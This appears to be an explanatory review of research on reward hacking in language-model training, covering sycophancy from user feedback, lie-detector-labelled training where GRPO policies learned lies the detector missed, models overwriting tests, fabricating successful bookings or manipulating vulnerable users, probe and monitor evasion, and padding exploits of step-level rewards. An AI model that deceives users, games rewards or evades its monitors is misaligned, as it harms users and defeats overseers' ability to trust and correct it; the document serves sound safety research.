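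Heart reactions have some value as a signal. A user whose share of heart reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation among users does not show that training a model to get more hearts makes people stay.

In a later project, Meta tried to increase engagement directly, but engagement fell with one model that had scored unusually well on a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, so optimising for users' reactions and preferences often worked as intended. The exception was version 12. On user traffic, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of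 the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged at all barely moved.

Before that release, version 12 had shown a warning sign by winning only 43.7% of the comparisons on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of over-optimisation. The reward in this project came mainly from a model of trained annotators' preferences, so the failure does not show the effect of thumbs ratings alone.

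Nie and colleagues studied thumbs ratings separately and concluded that models of such user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, which teaches a model to give long answers rather than ask. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues link this to the ChatGPT incident. The mood of earlier turns can also affect the predicted rating. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so a reward model can predict the rating from the kind of conversation, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. The team still uses predicted thumbs-ups, but only to help rank candidate answers for a training set.

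Average results can also hide harm to a small group. Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot in a therapy-like conversation. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and the profiles of those users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no worse than before training.

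The remedies in that study were unreliable too. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved benchmark scores. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book travel for users with a tool that failed. When trained on ratings alone, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. They tested no real users, so the study shows that training can find such strategies when some ratings reward them, but it doesn't show how often real ratings would.

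### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the company had trained with a more direct signal, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of realistic prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a drop of 64%, and to 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's replies was lower than GPT-4o's by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

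The similar drops suggest that the improvement carried over to real use. But OpenAI does not state whether the grader that measured sycophancy was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If it was not, both results could contain the same errors. Some outside evidence on a related behaviour also suggests improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder.

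OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes them in a comparison of the default model of August 2025 with an October update. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six categories of test for users under 18, and Astra scored higher than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI built those tests from deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores do not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

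## A lie detector used to label training data

A user who doesn't know that an answer is false may give it a thumbs-up. One possible remedy is to give the people who label training data a lie detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a language model trained on their labels becomes honest or learns to tell the lies the detector misses. They got both results, depending on how many lies the detector caught and how they trained the model.

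The hypothetical developer has two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers fail to notice lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers check the facts and prefer the truth. The developer pays for expensive labels on a small sample, trains a lie detector on them, and runs it on the remaining answers. Expensive labellers judge the answers it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.

### How the detector changes the labels

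Cundy and Gleave used large language models to write 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background includes a log entry about an app that recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it.

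Of the examples, 5% were used to train the detector and another 5% were held out for the final test, which left 58,500 for training the model. The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The probe was a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and its AUROC was 0.993. Its true positive rate, the share of lies it catches, depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. It could catch most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers, but to catch more than 99% of lies it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

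The labellers were simulated, with fixed rewards of +2 for a lie that the detector misses, +1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it catches. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two rewards in each pair into the chance that the labeller prefers the lie:

chance of preferring the lie = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

For an undetected lie this is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, which doesn't follow from their formula. A reward gap of 3 would produce 5%, and that is the gap between a detected lie and an undetected one, so they may have compared the wrong two rewards. The error makes little difference to their main results.

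### Two training methods, two outcomes

They trained models on these labels in two ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it produces during training. A reward model first learns to predict the labels. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, so the model learns to favour the preferred answer in each stored pair without writing new answers.

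To measure how often the trained models really lied, Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the background information. Its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time. GPT-4o had helped write the dataset, but it was not used in the detector or the preference labels, so the measure was reasonably independent.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
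|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Each row covers only 100 test questions and the grader makes some mistakes, so the results can't distinguish 8% from 15%. The gap between 93% and 8% is far too large for either problem to explain. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, mostly where the background included an instruction to lie or where the lie was trivial. Training with the more sensitive detector therefore produced a more honest model than the original, though an initial round of fine-tuning may explain some of the improvement.

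With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70% to 75%, although one appendix to the paper gives a threshold nearer 60%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO mostly learns how often the labels favour lies overall and can't tailor its answers to the detector. At a true positive rate of 82%, the labels favour the lie in 0.18 × 73% + 0.82 × 12%, or about 23%, of pairs. (Using the paper's 5% instead of 12% gives 17%.) The DPO model's 15% is a little below both figures, which fits their explanation reasonably well.

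### Why lying paid when the detector caught most lies

Suppose a policy lies indiscriminately, so that the detector catches its lies at the same rate t as the lies in the dataset. Its average reward is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, which requires t to be below one-third. A policy that lied indiscriminately would earn 0.29 at a true positive rate of 57% and −0.10 at 70%. By this calculation, every GRPO policy that Cundy and Gleave trained should have told the truth.

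But t describes the lies in the dataset, and a trained policy can tell different ones. Suppose the dataset contains 100 lies, each of a different kind, and the detector catches 70. A policy that tells all 100 kinds equally often gets an average reward of -0.10 per answer, while a policy that tells only the 30 kinds that pass gets 2. GRPO can move a policy from the first behaviour to the second, because a lie that would pass tends to score above the average of its group of eight answers and so becomes more likely in the next round. The relevant rate is therefore the share of the policy's own lies that the detector catches. By the end of training, the GRPO policies nearly always evaded the detector that had labelled their training data. DPO has only the two stored answers for each question, so it has far less opportunity to discover which lies pass.

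The same reasoning seems to imply that lying should also be the better strategy when the detector catches 95% of lies, since an undetected lie still earns a reward of 2. One likely obstacle is that the policy is trained on the scores of a reward model, which has to learn from the labels which lies the detector misses. With 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector that catches 57% leaves about 25,000 undetected examples to learn from, and one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900.

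Cundy and Gleave checked this by training a second reward model directly on the reward values, which are less noisy than choices between answers. Policies trained with this model kept lying at higher detector true positive rates than policies trained with the first. The second model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the policies' lying fell from about 90% to 25%, and Cundy and Gleave think the reward model's weakness alone can't explain such a steep drop. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a true positive rate that was safe in these experiments may not be safe for a more capable system.

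The weight of the KL penalty, β, made a large difference when the detector caught an intermediate share of lies. The reference model, a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred answers, seldom lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, policies trained with β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while raising β reduced lying towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. β made no significant difference to DPO.

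An invented example shows why a modest change in β can matter so much. Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 1,000 truthful answers. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so the best policy under the penalty multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). With β at 0.5 it lies less than 1% of the time, at 0.2 it lies 13% of the time, and at 0.1 it lies 96% of the time. (A learned reward model has its own scale, so these values of β don't carry over to the experiment.)

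### The saving in labels, and the limits of the experiment

A developer might avoid the problem by sending randomly chosen answers to the expensive labellers. If they check a share c of the answers, a lie earns 2 − 3c on average, and the policy has no detector to evade. However, random checking is expensive. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. Their cheap detector, trained on 300 lies, catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. Finding those 300 lies takes 3,000 expensive labels, and checking the flagged answers takes 15,000 more.

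If those 18,000 labels were used for random checks, they would cover 15% of the answers. A lie would then earn an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 (the paper prints 1.475), so the model would still be rewarded for lying. With the detector, the same number of labels lowers that average to 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. That is a strong reason to use a detector, but the −0.4 holds only while the model's lies resemble the ones the detector was built to catch.

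A cheaper scheme drops the human check and penalises every flagged answer automatically. In preliminary tests it gave similar results at true positive rates up to about 90%, but lying increased again above that, and one policy trained at 95% lied far more than expected. False positives could be the reason. When a person reviews each flag, a truthful answer flagged by mistake keeps its reward. Without the review it gets −1, and the reward model learns more from such cases about what the detector tends to flag.

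The results come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Tests on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though lying was rare at all three sizes when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Training and test questions came from the same source, so the experiment isolates exploited error from distribution shift, but a detector used in practice would also have to handle unfamiliar questions. The simulated labellers' preferences depended only on truth and detection, whereas real labellers also consider whether an answer is useful. For these reasons, the 70% threshold is a poor guide for other systems. The effects of detector sensitivity, exploration and the KL penalty are more likely to carry over.

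### Cases where a probe penalty helped

An earlier experiment had put a probe's output directly into the reward, with good results. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from the activations of a reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the ordinary reward R:

new reward = R − λ × S

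They set λ so that the ordinary reward counted for more than the probe. For each question, they had an open chat model generate up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward.

The test measured sycophancy in feedback on poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged how much the stated opinion changed the tone of the feedback. As the number of candidate answers grew, feedback chosen by the ordinary reward became more sycophantic, while feedback chosen by the new reward became less so. With a second reward model, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, and the probe reduced it further.

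GPT-4's judgement was noisy. In a trial on 20 poems, its verdict changed 17.5% of the time when Papadatos and Freedman reversed the order of the two comments, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A bigger limitation is that they never trained the chat model. Picking the best of 32 ordinary answers can exploit a flaw in the probe only if one of those answers happens to trigger it, whereas reinforcement learning can make answers that trigger a rare flaw common.

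More recently, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in reinforcement learning itself, to try to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each claim, and a second set of probes scores the result. The reward is that score multiplied by a language model's ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic, so a correction needs more than a high probe score to earn a high reward.

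The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes in deployment, and the 58% is a poor measure of what training on their scores achieved.

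Prasad and colleagues computed the training reward from a frozen copy of the original model. Cundy and Gleave did the same for their detector. The model in training could change the text that the probe judged, but not the activations that the probe used.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) removed that protection by probing the model as it trained. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three tasks with a known flaw in the reward, using ten seeds for each condition. In the coding task, the model could replace the tests that graded its program. In the medical task, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, it could earn points for detail by inventing facts.

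In the coding task, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs despite simple penalties based on a probe or a language-model judge. Wong and colleagues compared these real monitors with artificial ones, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. When a monitor's errors are random, no kind of cheating is safer than any other, so the policy can't learn to favour a safer kind. In the lie-detector experiment, the formula 2 − 3t would have held for every lie the policy could tell if the detector's errors had been random.

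Under the probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe gave cheating lower scores. This shift was not necessarily an adaptation to the probe, since a model that often cheats may come to represent cheating differently anyway. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift, but in some runs the model still cheated in the ways the probe had missed from the start.

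Light penalties did nothing to stop the cheating. Under the heaviest probe penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues then used these findings to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold so that the monitors caught more cheating, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped the answers that the probe flagged. Compared with no monitoring, the redesigned probe cut sycophancy in the medical task by 22.4 percentage points but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The redesigned judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flaw.

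In the biography task, the redesigned judge reduced invention by 86.2 points, while the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the false biographies in its own training data, but it caught only about 30% of those the policy later produced. A true positive rate measured on stored examples can therefore greatly overstate what a detector will catch during training.

A probe's training data may matter as much as how the developer applies the probe. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post from the same project, used a version of the coding task and found that a probe penalty prevented cheating in all three runs. That probe was trained on examples of the flaw in question, unlike the simple probe that failed in 2026. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the flaw, it also suppressed cheating. A developer can train such a probe only for a kind of cheating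 that has already been discovered.

### Training on a detector or selecting with it

MacDermott would use a detector only to accept or reject finished models. In his example, that gave 50% aligned models, while training on the detector gave about 10%. The effect of changing his assumptions is easiest to see in odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

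Selection multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 9 (90/10), which makes them even. If models are trained on a test that is easy to circumvent, nearly all of them pass, so the multiplier drops to about 1.

MacDermott compares this to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. If the donor stops strangers in the street, anyone who can translate it probably speaks French. If the donor first puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, people will look up the answer, and a correct translation will be very weak evidence that someone speaks French.

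Only 18% of models pass the test, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. How well selection works also depends heavily on the share of ideas that work. If that share is 1%, the same good test leaves only about 8% of accepted models aligned, and getting one accepted model takes an average of nine training runs.

If training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, selection becomes less reliable with every rejected model. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas works. If two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will get an aligned one 10% of the time,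 which is no better than having no test.

Repeated selection can also resemble training. MacDermott concedes that developers don't normally draw ideas at random until one clears a threshold. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, which also favours lucky results. If half of the misaligned models passed after several rounds of such adjustments, instead of 10%, the multiplier would fall from 9 to 1.8, and only 17% of accepted models would be aligned.

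A more fundamental objection is that ordinary training already relies on proxies for alignment, so developers can't avoid them all and have to decide which ones to train on. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post that surveys both sides, quotes Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Qwen experiments, as sharing this objection.

Training on a test may make it useless for selection, but it may also produce more aligned models. If the penalty raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer does better than with selection, even though passing the test is no longer evidence of alignment. If the share rises only to 30%, selection is still better. MacDermott's figure of 10% assumes that the penalty doesn't raise this share.

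The lie-detector experiment produced both outcomes. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, GRPO produced a policy that lied almost all the time and almost always evaded the detector, much as MacDermott would predict. With a detector that caught 95%, training produced a mostly honest policy. Selection alone would probably have failed in that setting, because without a detector the lie is labelled as the better response in 73% of pairs. Most training runs would presumably produce a model that lies, and a developer who rejected every bad model might have nothing left to release.

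A developer with more than one detector can train on some and keep others for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends splitting proxies this way, preferably choosing ones that fail in different ways. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to get past an output monitor, or a monitor that also read its reasoning, when trained against either one alone, but made no such progress when trained against both at once. Nanda suggests that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably train a fresh one afterwards for the final check. He is more worried about retraining the probe throughout training, which could leave a model whose activations no probe can read.

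Bronson Schoen, whom the post also quotes, considers a held-out detector essential. Without one, a developer who trains on a model's internal activations and then sees no bad behaviour can't tell whether the model has improved or has become harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda replies that probes are only one of many ways to examine a model's internals, and that if one fails, the others may still work.

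Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. Many lies from Cundy and Gleave's evasive GRPO policies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a second check with a lower threshold would have caught many of them, though with more false positives. The results from Wong and colleagues are less encouraging. In three of their coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. They caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. But a developer who relies on a held-out judge's accuracy from before training could accept a model that the judge can no longer assess, so the judge needs to be tested again on the trained model's answers.

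## Step-by-step scores added to a maths reward

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is more reliable than a lie detector or a user's rating. Such programs make mistakes too, but most of the problems in the experiments below came from a signal that researchers added to this reward.

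Researchers added step-by-step scores because one score per solution carries little information. If a twenty-step solution earns 0, the score doesn't show which step was wrong. GRPO also compares each answer with the others in its group, so it learns nothing when they all earn the same score. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a small Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. After one pass of training, the figure was still 39.9%.

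A process reward model scores every step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, so the model being trained can learn something even from a failed attempt. Some developers pay people to label the steps in the reward model's training data. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method, in which a language model finished each partial solution eight times and the latest step was labelled correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can therefore be labelled correct if the language model can still reach the right answer from there.

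These models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested theirs in *Stop Summation* on 1,024 answers that an older language model wrote for each MATH problem. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6%.

### From choosing answers to training on the scores

Gao and colleagues tested whether graders that work well for choosing answers also help in training. They maximised

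average of [α × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + C] − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where r₁ to r_K are the scores of the K steps, C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on step scores. In their runs a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned its score, which amounts to an α of 0.2.

Before this training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on final answers alone raised that to 30.6%. Adding an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a whole solution is correct, made no difference, probably because the exact check of the final answer already supplied that information. Adding step scores lowered accuracy to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data, and further in later passes, despite the KL penalty.

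One of the resulting solutions shows how padding raised the return. The problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The first five steps were headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", with no mathematics under them, and they scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored 0.12 to 0.20. The five headings contributed only 4.78 of the total return of 146.42, so nearly all of it came from the padding that followed.

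A model can raise its reward by collecting even a low step score many times. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each. It earns 8.6 points, 3.6 for the steps and 5 for the answer. A wrong solution with the same step scores earns only 3.6, but adding 34 filler steps at 0.15 each brings it to 8.7. If the developer cuts the weight on step scores to a tenth, the wrong solution needs 334 filler steps to score higher than the correct one. A smaller weight therefore increases the padding required but doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

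Dividing the total by the number of steps still rewards padding, because repeating the best step raises the average. If two steps score 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.75, and writing the second step nine more times raises it to 0.87. Gao and colleagues tested this remedy and a fixed penalty per step on solutions they had padded by hand. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

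### Clipping and differencing

Their first repair, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

new score = min(r − η, 0)

With η at 0.8, a step that scored 0.9 now earns 0, and a filler step that scored 0.15 earns −0.65. No step can earn more than zero, so extra steps can't raise the total, and the 34 filler steps lower it by 22.1 points. But clipping slightly favours short solutions, because every further step risks a deduction.

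Their second repair replaces each step's score with the difference between it and the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, because the final-answer reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For a solution with four steps:

| Step | Original score | Differenced score | Total from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 0.8 |
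| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The sum telescopes. Each score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first step's score remains. If the model inserts ten filler steps before the last one, the total is still 0.9.

The small model solved 30.6% of the MATH problems when rewarded for final answers alone. Adding step scores gave 30.3% with clipping alone, 30.7% with differencing alone, and 31.4% with clipping followed by differencing. Gao and colleagues then compared the combined repair with the final-answer reward on six models. When each model gave its most likely answer, the repaired step scores raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points in five models and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth. With randomly sampled answers, accuracy rose in all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

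### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Differencing resembles a much older technique. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, much as a map assigns a height to every place. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

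F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. They proved that with such a reward, every policy that is optimal in the modified task is also optimal in the original one, and vice versa. If γ is 1, the task must always end and the final situation must have a potential of zero. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the task.

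In a lecture, Klassen (2016) illustrates the theorem with a bicycle. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the developer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a forward move earns 2 points and a backward move still costs 1. Riding forward and back then earns 1 point per lap, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. With a potential-based bonus, a backward move also loses the 3 points that the forward move gained, so a lap costs 2 points, as it did before the bonus. The circling occurred in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away circled its starting point.

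The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how much each action is worth. A good potential lets learning start from better estimates without changing the goal. If the original reward gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, the shaped reward does too.

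Differencing doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. With γ at 1, the potential-based rewards from any situation to the end add up to −Φ(s), which is fixed before the model chooses its next step and so can't affect which step is best. In the last column of the table, by contrast, each step gets credit for its own score, which depends on what the model writes. That credit teaches the model to prefer high-scoring steps, but because of it the theorem can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Differencing does guarantee that the step scores add at most α to a solution's total, however long the solution is.

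The same column suggests why the two repairs work better together. After differencing, a filler step still gets a credit of 0.15 and a final step gets none, so the reward slightly favours writing another step. If the developer clips the scores first, the filler step's credit becomes −0.65.

### Exploits that don't depend on a sum

Cheng and colleagues also attributed the failure to summing step scores. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed within 25 updates, even when a tenth of the problems also had a final-answer reward. Their process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training worked much better when they replaced the sum with the minimum, which scores a solution by its worst step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, using only step scores, averaged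 49.3% on five maths tests, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% with final-answer rewards.

Those figures come from the best version saved during training. After about 270 updates, the run with only step scores failed as well, and the model began to give answers such as "Thank you" or no answer at all. A process reward model judges each step using only the text before it, so it can't penalise a harmless opening for having no solution after it.

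Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar failure with a process reward model from Alibaba, again using the minimum step score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult US competition, with step scores as the only reward. The model soon answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it earned the maximum reward of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero. They had earlier failed to raise the reward model's scores directly by inserting optimised strings of text into flawed solutions, but its resistance to that attack didn't protect it in training.

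Their second grader, from the company Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its estimate after the last one. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics:

- untrained model: 0.246
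- trained model: 0.641
- trained model, rephrased: 0.472

Training raised the average reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that increase. The other 57% could reflect features that survive rephrasing, such as a more elaborate structure. It isn't evidence of better mathematics, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

Rephrasing had seemed harmless in an earlier test, where Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions and the scores from a larger Skywork grader fell by only 0.02 on average. The two graders differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the pattern from the lie-detector experiments, where a detector looked more reliable on stored examples than it was in training.

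Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores together and used the product in place of the final-answer reward. Each extra step with a score below 1 makes the product smaller, so padding should lower the reward. But their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was still only 31.16% with the product, compared with 71.11% with final-answer rewards. Many wrong solutions with high scores were long and neatly structured, and repeated the same stock words.

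A 7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with both rewards, 92.33% with final-answer rewards and 92.00% with the product. Its size may not be the reason, because Agrawal and colleagues trained all of the smaller model's parameters but only a small added set in the larger one, which limits how far training can change it.

### Giving the final answer priority

Their remedy, VeriGate, uses the step scores only when the final-answer reward provides no training signal. If a group of eight solutions contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the final answers alone. If all eight are wrong, it uses the step scores. Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the group average and divided by the group's standard deviation.

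| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.11% | 39.80% | 15.10% |
| Product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 3.61% |
| Product, only when all answers are wrong | 71.00% | 39.60% | 25.30% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 67.70% | 34.00% | 7.23% |
| VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% | 27.71% |

The gate made most of the difference. Even the crude product did no visible harm on these tests when it was gated, while the more careful step credit did worse than final answers alone when it wasn't. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the credit stays the same if a trick shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover padding, or a trick that adds the same amount to every individual step score, which raises the sums for early steps more than the sums for late ones.

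The reported average improvement over final-answer rewards is about 20% in relative terms. Across six tests, the gain averages 3 percentage points, and most of it comes from AMC, another set of competition problems.

Agrawal and colleagues also scored solutions with a second process reward model, not used in training. Solutions from the model trained on the product scored 0.51 with the training reward model but 0.03 with the second one. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Fewer than 2% of either model's answers were correct in this test, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the difference.

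*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses the step scores on every problem but adjusts them for wrong answers. Its method, PROGRS, takes the average score of the wrong solutions in a group and subtracts it from each wrong solution's score. In one example, a fluent solution reached the wrong answer because it assumed that four unknowns were equal. It scored 0.736, but the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus was 0.093. Without the subtraction, every solution in a group with no right answers would get a positive bonus, and training would reinforce all of them.

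A small model trained with PROGRS solved 74.9% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, averaged over ten evaluation runs. Without the subtraction it solved 67.8%, slightly less than the 68.4% it solved when trained with final-answer rewards and the same number of attempts per problem. The advantage was less consistent in a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS scored higher on three of six tests, but a final-answer run scored higher on the other three, including a set of 2023 AMC problems, where it scored 66% and PROGRS scored 57%.

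### Where step scores helped

Step scores help most when the final-answer reward gives little guidance. Agrawal and colleagues trained their small model on only the 2,969 MATH problems that it had kept failing on every attempt. Accuracy on GSM8K was then 49.4% with final-answer rewards and 64.5% with the product of step scores, which had done so much damage in the main experiment. Both figures are below the 71.1% from final-answer rewards on the full set of problems.

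Cheng and colleagues got their best results by combining the two rewards, using the minimum instead of the sum and correct answers for only a tenth of the problems. Compared with final-answer rewards on all the problems, this raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 5 percentage points in three models. The 5-point gain is the least certain, because it came mostly from one 40-question test and falls to 0.6 points without it. The gains in the other two models don't depend on that test.

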